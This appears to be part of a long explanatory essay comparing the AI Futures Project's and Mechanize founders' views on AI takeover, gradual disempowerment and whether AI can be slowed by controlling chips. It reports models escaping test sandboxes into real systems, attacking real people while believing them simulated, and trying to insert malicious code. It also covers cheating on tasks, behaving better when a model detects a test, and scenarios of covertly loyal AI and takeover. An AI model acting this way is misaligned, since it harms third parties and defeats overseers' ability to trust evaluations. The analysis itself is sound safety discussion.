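In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In response, Anthropic checked its records, as described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, and found that its models had entered the real systems of three organisations. A further search turned up the January case. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

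Another incident happened in UK AISI's own tests, in which the institute asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and deliberately left it connected to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project, though UK AISI found that this caused no real-world harm.

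Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then recreated the test in a simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were not real. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problem was especially marked in Mythos 5.

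The founders could say that these failures were rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing as serious as the four cases it already knew about. The search would have missed anything that Claude failed to recognise, but its result makes it less likely that failures of this kind are frequent. The models were also trying to complete hacking exercises that people had given them, and there is no sign that they were planning to take over the world.

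The incidents also led to real corrections. UK AISI stopped leaving the internet connected by default, and Anthropic notified the affected organisations. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed some milder cases, all with minimal effects, including one in which Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website.

But newer models did not always behave better than older ones. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both Anthropic and UK AISI found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. Anthropic also became more worried about catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk from misaligned models "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *System Card* for Mythos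 5.1 (September 2026) raised the rating to low because the incidents had made the company less certain. GPT-5 may be easier to control than GPT-1, as the founders say, but GPT-1 was too weak to do much harm.

### Better behaviour or awareness of tests

By November, Anthropic was reporting that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, was less likely to escape from sandboxes in the company's controlled tests (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). A sandbox is an isolated environment meant to limit what a program can reach.

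The founders would expect this pattern, in which a fault appears, the company works on it, and a later model shows less of it. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, noted that the company's investigations had found its newest model more aware of its situation, including when it was being tested, than other recent models. A model that suspects a test may behave differently when it thinks its actions are real. XenoSpectrum reported in October that Anthropic and UK AISI already disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the tests.

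A small experiment suggests that both explanations may be partly right. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task designed to tempt them to cheat. Fable 5.2, the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, cheated in 34% of attempts, compared with 57% for Fable 5.1. When peralice added a line telling the models that the task measured their behaviour, Fable 5.2's rate fell to 7%, but Fable 5.1's fell only to 53%.

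The newer model therefore cheated less even without the warning, though it may have detected signs of a test anyway. It was also far more sensitive to the warning than its predecessor. peralice spent only a couple of days on the work and called the results very tentative.

In its audit, Anthropic looked inside the model for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a choice. cheema reported that Anthropic found such signs in 43% of the records for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. That count leaves out records in which the model seemed to suspect a test but did not act on it, so suspicion may be more common. cheema's main complaint was that Anthropic barely estimated how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even whether the behaviour got better or worse.

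Thinking that it is being tested could make a model behave better or worse. Fable 5.2 cheated less after the warning, but Mythos 5 attacked real people partly because it had persuaded itself that they were part of a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model seems to think nothing is real. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Signs that a model recognises tests are a reason to trust its good results less, but they do not show how often it would misbehave outside a test.

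Suppose instead that a company shelved a new model because it did badly in alignment tests. The founders could point out that the tests worked and that the company acted on the results. The AI Futures Project could reply that the decision was voluntary, that the model's faults were visible, and that a better-behaved model might pass the same tests without being safer.

Outside checks on the companies' own judgements are still limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have blocked publication of the review, although it removed nothing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment was still low.

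Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) cites experience with earlier models as one reason to think severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in current ones. It also notes that capabilities and behaviour might change suddenly as models grow. Experience with earlier models would then be a poor guide, which is the situation the AI Futures Project fears most.

### What odds each side gives

The two sides rarely give odds for the same event. Kokotajlo mostly talks about humans losing control, while Barnett talks about AI directly causing human extinction.

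| Stated | Who | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | Kokotajlo | Humans lose control of AI under current conditions | More likely than not |
| Nov 2026 | Kokotajlo | Misaligned AI is in charge within a couple of years, without a substantial slowdown | Probable |
| 2026 | Kokotajlo | Total catastrophe even if governments adopt Plan A | About 15% |
| Aug 2026 | Lifland | A misaligned AI that has taken over kills all humans | Under 50% |
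| Undated post | Barnett | AI directly causes human extinction | Very low; no number |

The AI Futures Project has also used a figure of 75% for AI takeover in an unrestricted race, but only to illustrate how a limit on risk might work. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* gives no probability. It argues that the most plausible future risks are ones that already have precedents, such as flattery and cheating on tasks, and it rejects the idea that AI will inevitably kill everyone. This position is compatible with a wide range of probabilities.

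Lifland's estimate applies only if a misaligned AI has already taken over. Many of his co-authors were close to 50% when they wrote *AI 2027*. If takeover is slightly more likely than not, and slightly fewer than half of takeovers lead to extinction, the overall chance of extinction is about a quarter. That figure combines Kokotajlo's and Lifland's estimates, and neither of them has given it, but it is a better comparison with Barnett's "very low" than Kokotajlo's estimate of the odds of losing control.

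Lifland thinks people might survive because a powerful AI would need only a very small share of its resources to keep them alive. It might care about them slightly, or it might move them out of the way, perhaps to Antarctica. Barnett would not count that outcome as extinction in his estimate, but Kokotajlo would still count it as a loss of control.

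## Whether an economy run by AI is a loss of control

People could lose control of the world without any AI attacking or deceiving them. In 2023, about two years before he co-founded Mechanize, Barnett described this as his best guess at how AI might lead to disaster. In his account, AI improves gradually and employers replace workers with it. Within one to ten years, the share of the economy that AI and robots produce rises from 10% to nearly 100%. People retire because their work is no longer worth much. Humans keep their official titles, but AI makes the real decisions. At first almost all the AIs are content to work for humans, but their values slowly drift and eventually they decide to follow different rules. Humans end up powerless or extinct, perhaps within a few years or decades.

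Barnett thought this was somewhat likely and would be very bad. He was not sure what to do about it, because it could happen even if developers aligned AI almost perfectly. He still put the chance below 50%, mainly because people could ask AI to predict the problem and help them avoid it.

Kulveit came across this description in 2025 and compared it with what Mechanize's founders were now writing. He thought that Barnett's forecast had hardly changed, but that Barnett now considered the outcome good and wanted it sooner. He also noticed that Barnett had once known of a way to avoid that outcome, which the founders left out when they argued that full automation was inevitable.

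Barnett replied that his views had changed, but less than Kulveit thought, and that the 2023 story was still his best guess at how things could go wrong. He said he should have distinguished between two kinds of disempowerment: AI taking power by force, which he objects to, and people willingly handing it over through law and trade. He thinks the result of the second will probably be good, or at least morally neutral, and he hopes his work will help bring it about.

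The 2023 story does not fit neatly into either category because it begins with a voluntary handover and ends with AI refusing to obey, when people can no longer do anything about it. Someone who approves of the handover still needs a reason to expect AI to keep obeying people afterward.

### How people could lose influence peacefully

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains why such a handover might go badly even if no AI planned it. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people influence them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people to keep them running. The paper argues that this need may matter more. It is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

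People are both the workers and the customers in the economy. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and Kulveit and colleagues put the share that goes to workers at around 60%. Companies make coffee and build houses because people have wages to spend on them. If AI did the work, that money would go elsewhere, and companies would have less reason to make what ordinary people want.

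Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Their need for educated workers and willing soldiers gave them a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator has to worry that the police will refuse an order or that crowds will revolt. AI could do the work of the police and the army and help a government predict protests and stop them early.

Culture has a similar limit, because a movement that ruins its followers tends to die out with them. But ideas that AI systems create and spread among themselves would not need human followers to survive.

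Competition would push companies and countries to hand decisions to AI. A company that insists on human managers may lose business to one that lets AI decide, and a country that insists on human generals may fall behind its rivals. Voters could try to use the government to protect their place in the economy, but companies that profit from automation could spend some of that money on changing voters' minds.

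In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay rich but have less and less say in what happens. In the more severe one, AI outbids people for land, energy and raw materials until many cannot afford necessities. They think this could plausibly lead to human extinction.

Co-author David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told Wiblin in August 2025 that he saw a 70% to 80% chance of "doom" by 2100. He meant the destruction of much of what humanity values, a broader category than extinction. The figure is his personal judgement. *Gradual Disempowerment* explains how people could lose influence, but the mechanism alone is not enough to estimate how likely that is.

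*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that a slow danger gives people time to understand it and respond, with powerful AI to help them. Barnett was optimistic in 2023 for much the same reason. This is a good reply if automation takes several decades, but in Barnett's own story it takes ten years at most. People also have the most bargaining power before AI replaces them, so if they waited until the problem was obvious, a strike would no longer matter.

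Another way to avoid gradual disempowerment would be to stop AI from improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. Plan A would interrupt it. Mechanize's founders cannot make this objection to those accounts, because they think nobody can prevent full automation.

### Sharing laws with AI

The founders expect AI to have good reasons to treat people decently. In the 2025 interview with Patel, Erdil argued that AI systems will develop within an economy whose laws and customs help everyone cooperate. By the time they were strong enough to overthrow people, they would already be earning almost all the income, so they would gain little by taking the rest and would damage rules they relied on themselves. He compared this to the United States, which could easily invade Guatemala but has little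 reason to.

Besiroglu added that conflicting aims are not enough to cause a war. Usually something else has to go wrong, such as one side misjudging the other's strength. Otherwise both sides do better by negotiating.

Patel answered with the example of the East India Company, which could have kept trading with India's Mughal rulers but took over instead. He also thought a negotiation between very unequal sides could itself end in a takeover, with people accepting meagre concessions because they had no hope of winning. Besiroglu replied that a peaceful outcome would be much less worrying, since people might still benefit from a far larger economy. By this point they disagreed more about how bad the outcome would be than about what might happen.

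AI could also harm people without breaking any laws. When someone asked Barnett about AIs buying up farmland until many people could no longer provide for themselves, he agreed that mass destitution and death would be bad, whoever caused it. He thought it was unlikely, because AI would create so much wealth that society could easily provide for everyone. That is a good reason to think an automated economy could afford to support people, but it leaves open who would make sure that it did.

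Erdil's view of history makes this problem harder. He told Patel that people's values depend mostly on their economic circumstances. He argued that slavery ended largely because industrialisation made it inefficient, noting that Russia freed its serfs in the 1860s without pressure from Britain. He thinks people have always valued equality, but farming societies suppressed it because authoritarian rule worked better for them.

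Erdil used this account to argue that people today can do little to shape the values of the distant future, but it is close to the one in *Gradual Disempowerment*. If people gained freedom partly because industrial economies worked better with free workers, their freedom may be less secure in an economy that needs no workers.

### Losing a familiar world

Erdil suspects that much of the fear of AI is really fear of rapid change. He would be surprised if biological humans were still making all the important decisions in a million years, even if nobody ever built advanced AI. Patel replied that AI might change the world in a different direction, not just more quickly.

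Barnett has made a similar argument about existential risk. Hunter-gatherers could have seen farming as a threat to everything that mattered, and in a sense they would have been right, because war, slavery and population replacement wiped out entire cultures. But humanity survived and eventually became much richer. He thinks people today would likewise be giving up a familiar world for progress and prosperity, and he is happy to do so.

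The comparison with hunter-gatherers is a fair warning against treating every lost way of life as the end of the world. But many of the people whose cultures disappeared never agreed to trade them for anything, and most of the benefits went to other people's descendants. If people today are in the hunter-gatherers' position, they have little reason to find the comparison reassuring.

Kulveit and colleagues also compare humanity's future to the experience of displaced peoples. Indigenous artists in North America can use modern tools to make more elaborate work and reach more people than their ancestors could, but their cultures are marginal in the countries where they live. Human culture might likewise flourish under AI but have little influence on anything important.

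### Income without wages

Mechanize's founders compared a fully automated economy to Qatar, but Qatar is also an example of what Kulveit and colleagues fear. They discuss rentier states, which depend more on income such as oil revenue than on their citizens, so they can pay less attention to what their citizens want. Qatar's citizens are rich, but they live under a hereditary ruler they cannot vote out.

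Norway also earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, so this kind of income does not always weaken citizens' power. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and its government still depends on people who work and pay taxes.

State payments could make people more dependent on a government that no longer depends on them. This applies to both the welfare spending the founders expect and Plan A's dividend. Kokotajlo acknowledges the problem, and told 80,000 Hours that people's political power comes partly from their money, their contribution to the economy and the army, and their ability to move abroad. If citizens become "just mouths to feed", governments will have less reason to care about them.

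Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, suggest that this may be too pessimistic. Developed countries already spend heavily on people whose labour the market values little, especially the elderly, and such payments could continue indefinitely. Pensioners may be an unusually favourable case, though, because the workers who pay for them have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves. People who own thousands of robots need not expect to lose them all.

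Trammell and Ho rank the ways of supporting people by how much control each gives them over machines and other capital. A basic income gives citizens very little control beyond their votes. Under a sovereign wealth fund, the government owns shares on their behalf and can use them to influence companies. Citizens would have more control if they owned the shares themselves, since they could vote as shareholders and keep receiving dividends if a company moved abroad. They would have the most control if each had a switch that could turn off some equipment, much as workers can now withhold their labour. Trammell and Ho admit that this may sound cartoonish and that a badly designed version would be very dangerous.

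Plan A's dividend is a cash payment, so by itself it ranks low on this scale. Kokotajlo would add measures to keep voters well informed, including honest AI advisers and limits on using AI for political persuasion. In the scenario's epilogue, people also receive a form of capital, namely tickets to a share of outer space. A commenter on the scenario put each share at about one ten-billionth of everything humanity might reach.

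| | Mechanize's founders | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|
| Main sources of income | Investments, welfare, charity, family, and jobs in which customers prefer a human | A state dividend from the sale of permits for robots and computing power |
| Control over capital | Whatever people already own or can buy | Little at first, then a share of space |
| People outside rich countries | No specific payment; Barnett expects enough wealth for everyone | A smaller payment from the United States |
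| Protection for political power | Existing democracy | Public AI research, honest AI advisers and limits on persuasion |

The payment to other countries is much smaller than the American dividend. According to a news item on the trading platform Webull, it averages $1,200 a year for each of about 4 billion adults and rises to $10,000 by 2035. By then each American adult would receive at least $1 million. The payment excludes China because China has its own AI boom. Even under the more detailed plan, then, most of the world would live on money from a foreign government they could not vote for.

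### Rule by a few people

Kulveit and colleagues worry about a world that no human really controls. AI could also give one person control of almost everything. In the AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, Kastner (2025) imagines the head of a leading AI company secretly making its AI loyal to himself. The AI helps him gain influence over the government and the public until elected leaders have only ceremonial roles. People enjoy peace, prosperity and new medicines, but one man controls most of the future. Kastner says the outcome could be much worse, such as a police state or genocide.

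Kastner assumes that developers can give AI the aims they intend, but that nobody can reliably check what those aims are. He also assumes that one company is far ahead and that its head is willing to seize power. He admits that the first two assumptions are in tension. If nobody can check an AI's aims, the company's head cannot be sure that it is loyal to him.

Members of the AI Futures Project put the chance of a company head becoming dictator at 2% to 20% if AI itself does not take over. Kokotajlo thinks humans will probably lose control to AI, so his overall estimate would be less than half of whatever figure he chose.

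One commenter on the LessWrong copy of the scenario doubted that subtle manipulation could shift political power so far, and guessed that it would multiply the very low initial odds of a dictatorship by ten at most. But a tenfold increase from 0.2% would make the chance about 2%, which is high for an outcome that might be permanent.

Whether faster automation spreads power or concentrates it depends largely on where it happens first. If many competing companies automate ordinary jobs, one owner won't necessarily get far ahead of the others. Erdil expects something like this, but he conceded to Patel that a software-only explosion would be different, because one person's preferences could then have much more influence. He still doubted that anyone could lock in society's values for millions of years.

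Even gradual automation could make a few people very powerful, because thousands of businesses might buy their AI from the same two or three suppliers. Kokotajlo expects one to three companies to eventually do most of the world's work, and he wants companies in several countries to reach similar levels of ability so that none can dominate. Mechanize directly helped the companies already ahead in AI by selling them its training tasks.

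In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, Barnett also called a permanent worldwide totalitarian regime an important existential risk. This is partly why he would rather the United States won a technological race than China, although he prefers compromise with China to reckless racing.

A slowdown could also put too much power in the hands of a government. One commenter on the announcement by Kokotajlo and colleagues thought that once voters cared enough about AI, American politicians would compete to offer the simplest answer, taking over the companies. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that transparency alone would not stop a president who wanted to be a dictator. In the Plan A scenario, voters demand that politicians take tests on newly invented lie detectors, but Kokotajlo acknowledged that rulers could use the same machines to find and remove disloyal officials.

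Kastner thinks secretly loyal AI would be considerably easier to prevent than misalignment, and he would start by making companies more transparent. Greater transparency would be useful under either side's forecast, and a government could require it without delaying full automation.

### Whether AI successors would matter morally

Barnett is less troubled than his critics by humans losing their central place, partly because he thinks the AIs' lives will matter too. He predicts that digital people will eventually have most of the world's friendships, discoveries and moments of joy. He thinks caring only about the human species may one day seem as arbitrary as caring only about one's own tribe. He expects people and AIs to live together peacefully and would consider it a tragedy if AI turned violent.

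This affects his estimate of about a 1% chance that all intelligent life from Earth will die out this century, because he counts AIs as survivors. The estimate excludes futures in which AIs have replaced every human, so it cannot be compared with other people's estimates of human extinction.

The AI Futures Project also takes the interests of AIs seriously. In Plan A's epilogue, slavery and torture are banned throughout space, and the plan's supplement on space acknowledges that it may take advanced AI to work out how to define those terms precisely. Both sides can therefore agree that some AIs might matter morally, but it doesn't follow that every possible AI civilisation would be a good replacement for a human one.

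Kulveit and colleagues imagine an economy devoted to enormous calculations that serve no purpose people would recognise. If the machines doing them felt nothing, the economy's growth might benefit nobody. Barnett's comparison of AIs with other tribes assumes that AIs have feelings, as members of another tribe certainly do, but nobody yet knows whether this is true.

If AIs matter morally, paying for people's retirement also becomes harder. In the founders' comparison with Qatar, AIs are the migrant workers, who receive few of the benefits. But in the peaceful future Barnett describes, AIs have legal rights and society hires them fairly. AIs with rights might expect to keep what they earned. People would then have to live on taxes the AIs agreed to pay, or on property the AIs agreed to respect.

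Barnett's case for speed still rests mainly on the benefits to people alive today, not on the value of AI lives. He also doubts that objective morality exists, so he would not expect an argument to prove his critics' preferences mistaken.

### Facts and values

Evidence could settle parts of this dispute. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the shares of the economy's income going to workers and to AI, and the fraction of major corporate decisions made by AI. If wages fell sharply in several countries while voting rights and welfare payments held up, the founders' confidence in democracy would look more reasonable. That confidence would look less reasonable if governments became less responsive as they relied less on taxing wages. Whether a few suppliers come to dominate AI is also a question of fact. Whether AIs have feelings is presumably one too, although there is no agreed test.

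No measurement can show how much people should mind losing control if they remain rich and safe. Someone who values self-government for its own sake would see comfortable dependence as a serious loss, while someone who cares mainly about health and prosperity might consider the trade worthwhile. People can also agree that AIs have feelings and still disagree about how to weigh an AI's interests against a human's.

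The AI Futures Project is open to humans eventually giving up control. One of the scenario's authors wrote in reply to a comment that by the end of Plan A, people should mostly be handing decisions over to AI. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* similarly argues that aligned AI could govern better than selfish and closed-minded humans, and that refusing to hand over control might be a grave mistake. Kokotajlo and his colleagues want people to have years to find out whether AI can be trusted with that control.

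Barnett wants the handover to be voluntary as well. But if companies and countries give AI control because they would otherwise lose to rivals that do, they will have little choice, and most people affected by those decisions will have no part in them.

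## Whether AI development can be slowed at all

Competition may push companies and countries to hand decisions to AI even if they don't want to. Mechanize's founders think competition also leaves them no choice about building that AI. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to a stream that reaches the valley floor despite any barriers people put in its way.

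Their view is a form of technological determinism, which holds that physics and economics determine which technologies appear, and in what order, more than choice does. They defend it almost entirely with historical examples, so the strength of their argument depends on those examples.

### Inventions that several people made at once

The founders conclude from cases of simultaneous invention that an invention follows quickly once the things it depends on exist. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium. British and German engineers developed the jet engine separately in the 1930s. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones.

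These cases show that one inventor who holds back makes little difference, because somebody else is usually close behind. A single company deciding whether to join the AI race is in much the same position. But nobody was trying to stop the telephone, and a government that controlled all the world's copper wire could have delayed it, however many people had thought of it.

The founders' newest example suggests a way to slow AI down. Using Nvidia's revenue, they estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained the model in 2022. If new AI follows this soon after the computing power it needs, a government that can restrict computing power can slow AI development.

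### Civilisations that developed separately

The founders also point out that when Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had irrigation, street grids, money, tax collectors and a professional army, even though they had been developing separately from Europe for more than 10,000 years. The founders take this as a sign that there is often only one efficient solution to a problem.

Luke Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI that would work on behalf of individual people. In *Technocalvinism*, he replied that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport. Some historians explain this by the lack of suitable animals. Drago answers that people could have pushed carts, and that the Incas had llamas but still loaded goods onto the animals' backs. He adds that Roman builders made an extremely durable concrete that nobody could reproduce for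 nearly two thousand years.

These examples count against the founders' boldest claim, that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever it chooses. They are less damaging to the claim that useful technologies are eventually adopted, since wheels are now common in Mexico. Drago calls that version unfalsifiable, because its defenders can always say that a missing technology will come later.

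But even if the founders are right about where development ends up, the Aztecs are a poor example for anyone who thinks delay is impossible. In 1519 they had no iron tools, although people in Europe and Asia had been making them for more than two thousand years. Two societies can follow similar paths and reach the same point millennia apart, a far longer gap than the delay of about ten years that Plan A proposes.

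### Technologies that governments tried to stop

The founders accept that governments have held back nuclear power, but they say this was easy because coal and gas do the same job. They think the real test is a technology with no substitute, such as nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite efforts to stop them.

Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, though many more could build them. Governments have limited their spread partly by tracking uranium and plutonium, which are hard to produce in secret. So nuclear weapons are a good example of a technology that nobody could prevent but that governments kept from most of the world for decades.

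Printing and encryption were much harder to control. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored printers but could not stop the growth of Protestantism. In the 1990s, the United States classed strong encryption as a weapon and tried to make companies build in government access, but its efforts collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet. Any competent workshop could build a press, and anyone with a computer could copy a program. Anyone can also copy an AI algorithm once it is published, but data centres are physical facilities that cannot be copied in this way.

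Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century failed because smugglers took the designs abroad. American controls on selling AI chips to China have the same weakness, since they also try to keep technology from a country that badly wants it. This is a reason to prefer a limit that both countries agree to.

The founders admit that human cloning looks like a real counterexample, since scientists could probably do it and the world has chosen not to. They answer that cloning would take decades or even centuries to give a country any advantage, and that only about one generation has passed since it became feasible. This reply is fair, because countries that give up such distant rewards might still be unwilling to give up something that could make them rich within a few years.

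The founders now make a narrower claim, that efforts to prevent a technology fail when it offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages. AI may well offer such advantages. But most of their examples of failure involve things that were easy to copy or make in secret, and the most advanced AI still depends on huge numbers of chips that very few factories can produce.

### What follows if automation is inevitable

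The founders argue that humanity cannot give up such a technology altogether, but they write that "delaying or regulating its use may be possible." The AI Futures Project told Axios much the same thing about superintelligence, and Plan A proposes only a delay. The two groups disagree about this much less than the essay's title suggests.

Even if full automation is inevitable, it does not follow that it should come sooner. Death is inevitable, and hardly anyone sees that as a reason to die sooner. The founders seem to recognise this, because they argue separately that full automation would be good. If it would be bad, or good only after more preparation, its inevitability would be a reason to use the remaining time well.

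Mechanize's founders also say that the only real choice is whether to hasten automation or wait for others to start it. But if people can hasten it, its date is not fixed, and if they can't, Mechanize's work won't make medical treatments arrive sooner. The essay's last line invites engineers to help accelerate the inevitable. In response, Drago compares the founders to Karl Marx, who called revolution a law of history but also wrote a pamphlet urging people to start one.

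The founders could fairly reply that speeding up is easier than slowing down, because one company can bring a date forward by itself, whereas delaying it requires nearly everyone's cooperation. That is a good argument against a plan that must last forever or that one country must carry out alone for many years. It applies less to Plan A, which has a target date and includes China.

### Changing the order

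Drago thinks people can also choose which technologies arrive first. Researchers call this differential technological development, which means speeding up safer or protective technologies so that they are ready before the dangerous ones. His main example is renewable energy. It once cost far more than coal, but governments and investors paid for it until it could compete. He also mentions the Moon landings and AI itself. Google published the research behind today's language models instead of keeping it secret, and OpenAI began as a nonprofit whose donors did not expect a return. Drago thinks choices like these brought human-level AI decades closer.

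If he is right, people have already moved AI's arrival by decades, though in the direction Mechanize wants.

Drago would like the next such effort to go into AI that helps workers instead of replacing them. The founders think this kind of AI will lose to AI that replaces workers. They say a vacuum helps one person clean one room faster, but a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. Drago answers that people who want to stay employed far outnumber the companies that want to replace them, so the makers of helpful tools would have more customers and could improve their products faster. He warns that this would have to happen while people still have wages to spend.

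Drago's argument gives good reason to expect a large market for such tools over the next few years. It is less convincing about the long run, because once a robot can do the whole job cheaply, an employer who keeps the cleaner has to pay for both a person and a tool. Drago's company would also profit if he were right, just as Mechanize would profit from the opposite belief. He says he can't guarantee that his approach would work.

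Kulveit objects that the founders treat humanity's ability to coordinate as fixed, when it can grow. In the sixteenth century, no king could send officials to count another king's printing presses. By the 1990s, American and Russian inspectors were visiting each other's nuclear missile bases. A list of technologies that earlier governments failed to control may therefore understate what later ones can do. But coordination may not improve as quickly as AI does.

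### Finding the chips

A deal to slow AI would be easiest to enforce through chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, according to a United Nations brief on verification (2025). Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten that only a few companies can design AI chips and only a few factories can make them, all in the United States, China or places that depend heavily on one of the two. The American and Chinese governments could order the factories to sell only to licensed customers and send inspectors to check.

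Most existing chips are in data centres the size of small cities, each using as much electricity as a power station produces. Inspectors could trace many of the others through sales records. On this basis, the AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of all chips. According to 80,000 Hours, the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre.

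Alexander thinks the equipment would take one or two years to prepare. That may be too long, because the group's November forecasts put the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.

Research on smuggling gives some idea of how many chips inspectors might miss. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated how many chips had entered China illegally by the end of 2025, using evidence about chips that went missing from legitimate suppliers and about chips on sale in China. The two approaches gave fairly similar answers, and Epoch's combined estimate was the equivalent of 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That was about 3% of the world's AI computing power, or roughly as much as Musk's company xAI had at the time.

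The smuggled share was therefore twice the 1.5% that the AI Futures Project expects inspectors to miss. But many smuggled chips are probably in ordinary Chinese data centres that the government could declare. The world's stock is also growing fast. The group's scenario has the equivalent of about 200 million H100s by the start of 2029, and 660,000 would be only about 0.3% of that. The more serious problem for the 98.5% estimate is that it relies partly on sales records, which smugglers deliberately make misleading.

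Kokotajlo worries that even the Chinese government may not know where all its chips are. It might sincerely want a deal and still be unable to prove it wasn't hiding anything. He would like the United States to either enforce its export controls properly or repeal them.

### How far a hidden project could get

In one branch of the scenario, the Chinese government hides smuggled chips beneath a hydroelectric station and tries to build superintelligence in secret. The group calculates that the project would take more than ten years. One reader found the estimate baffling, because the leading companies in the scenario are only about a year from superintelligence when the deal begins.

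The hidden project would move more slowly because it has far fewer chips. The group estimates that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the same rule works in reverse, a project with a tenth of a leading company's chips would take five years to do what the company could do in one, and a project with a hundredth would take 25. Stolen or published research would shorten those times, which is one reason Plan A tries to slow the discovery of new algorithms. How long the project would take therefore depends heavily on how many chips stay hidden and how much research it can copy.

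Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that people who worry about hidden projects often miss what their worry implies. If a secret project with a tiny share of the world's chips could reach superintelligence in two years, the largest companies could probably do it in a few months, and the present race would be even more dangerous than he thinks. If AI progress depends on enormous numbers of chips, as Erdil believes, hidden projects pose little threat and governments can control the pace of AI fairly easily.

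Erdil's view of how AI improves therefore makes a slowdown look more feasible, though also less necessary. If AI cannot advance quickly without vast new supplies of chips, it is hard to argue that nobody could slow it down by controlling those chips.

Plan A's openness is supposed to make cheating harder in the declared data centres too. If government inspectors came once a month, a company could do something dangerous as soon as they left, or disguise it as safety research. Kokotajlo wants research records published as the work happens, so that competitors with the expertise to recognise a problem and a strong incentive to report it can see it immediately.

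### How long a deal might last

A treaty can fail even when nobody cheats. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, had one of the most extensive verification systems ever negotiated, according to Tufts Now (2026). Russia suspended its participation in 2023 during the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026. The day before it expired, PBS's *The last U.S.-Russian nuclear pact is about to expire* (2026) reported that Vladimir Putin had offered to observe its limits for another year, but Donald Trump had not committed to doing the same.

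Mikhail Troitskiy, who studies Russian and American nuclear policy, told Tufts Now that such treaties depend more on deliberate political signals than on growing danger. If he is right, the AI Futures Project may be relying too much on fear of AI to bring the two governments together.

Alexander also mentions the nuclear deal with Iran, which lasted barely two years. New START and its predecessor together lasted about thirty years, so Plan A's ten years would not be unusually long for an arms control agreement. But one Plan A author gives a 35% to 40% chance that the deal would collapse or become much less effective within five years. If that risk stayed the same for the next five, the chance over ten years would be about 60%. The author hopes that better AI would make the deal more stable, but isn't confident of this.

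The deal would also become harder to enforce over time. Alexander expects chips and algorithms to keep improving, so an AI that now needs a city-sized data centre might one day need only the computers in a university department. Inspectors could not find every cluster that small, and stopping the improvement completely might require authoritarian measures. He thinks the world has a few decades at most before this becomes a serious problem.

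These limits matter more if dangerous AI is a long way off. If it would otherwise arrive around 2030, a deal signed in 2029 would be most needed while chips were still easy to find. If Erdil's 2040 date is right, the same deal would be most effective while the systems it restricted were not very dangerous, and it might collapse just as it became useful.

### What happens if the deal collapses

Tom Davidson argues in *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, published by the research organisation Forethought, that Plan A could make a collapse much worse because it slows improvements in algorithms but lets countries keep building data centres. He calculates that the world would have about 100 times as much computing power by 2033 as in 2030, and that this would grow another 100-fold by 2040.

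The group's rule is that ten times the computing power makes an intelligence explosion five times as fast. By that rule, an explosion would be 25 times as fast in 2033 and about 600 times as fast in 2040. One that would have taken a year without the deal might take two weeks in 2033, or less than a day in 2040. Many more companies and countries would also be able to start one.

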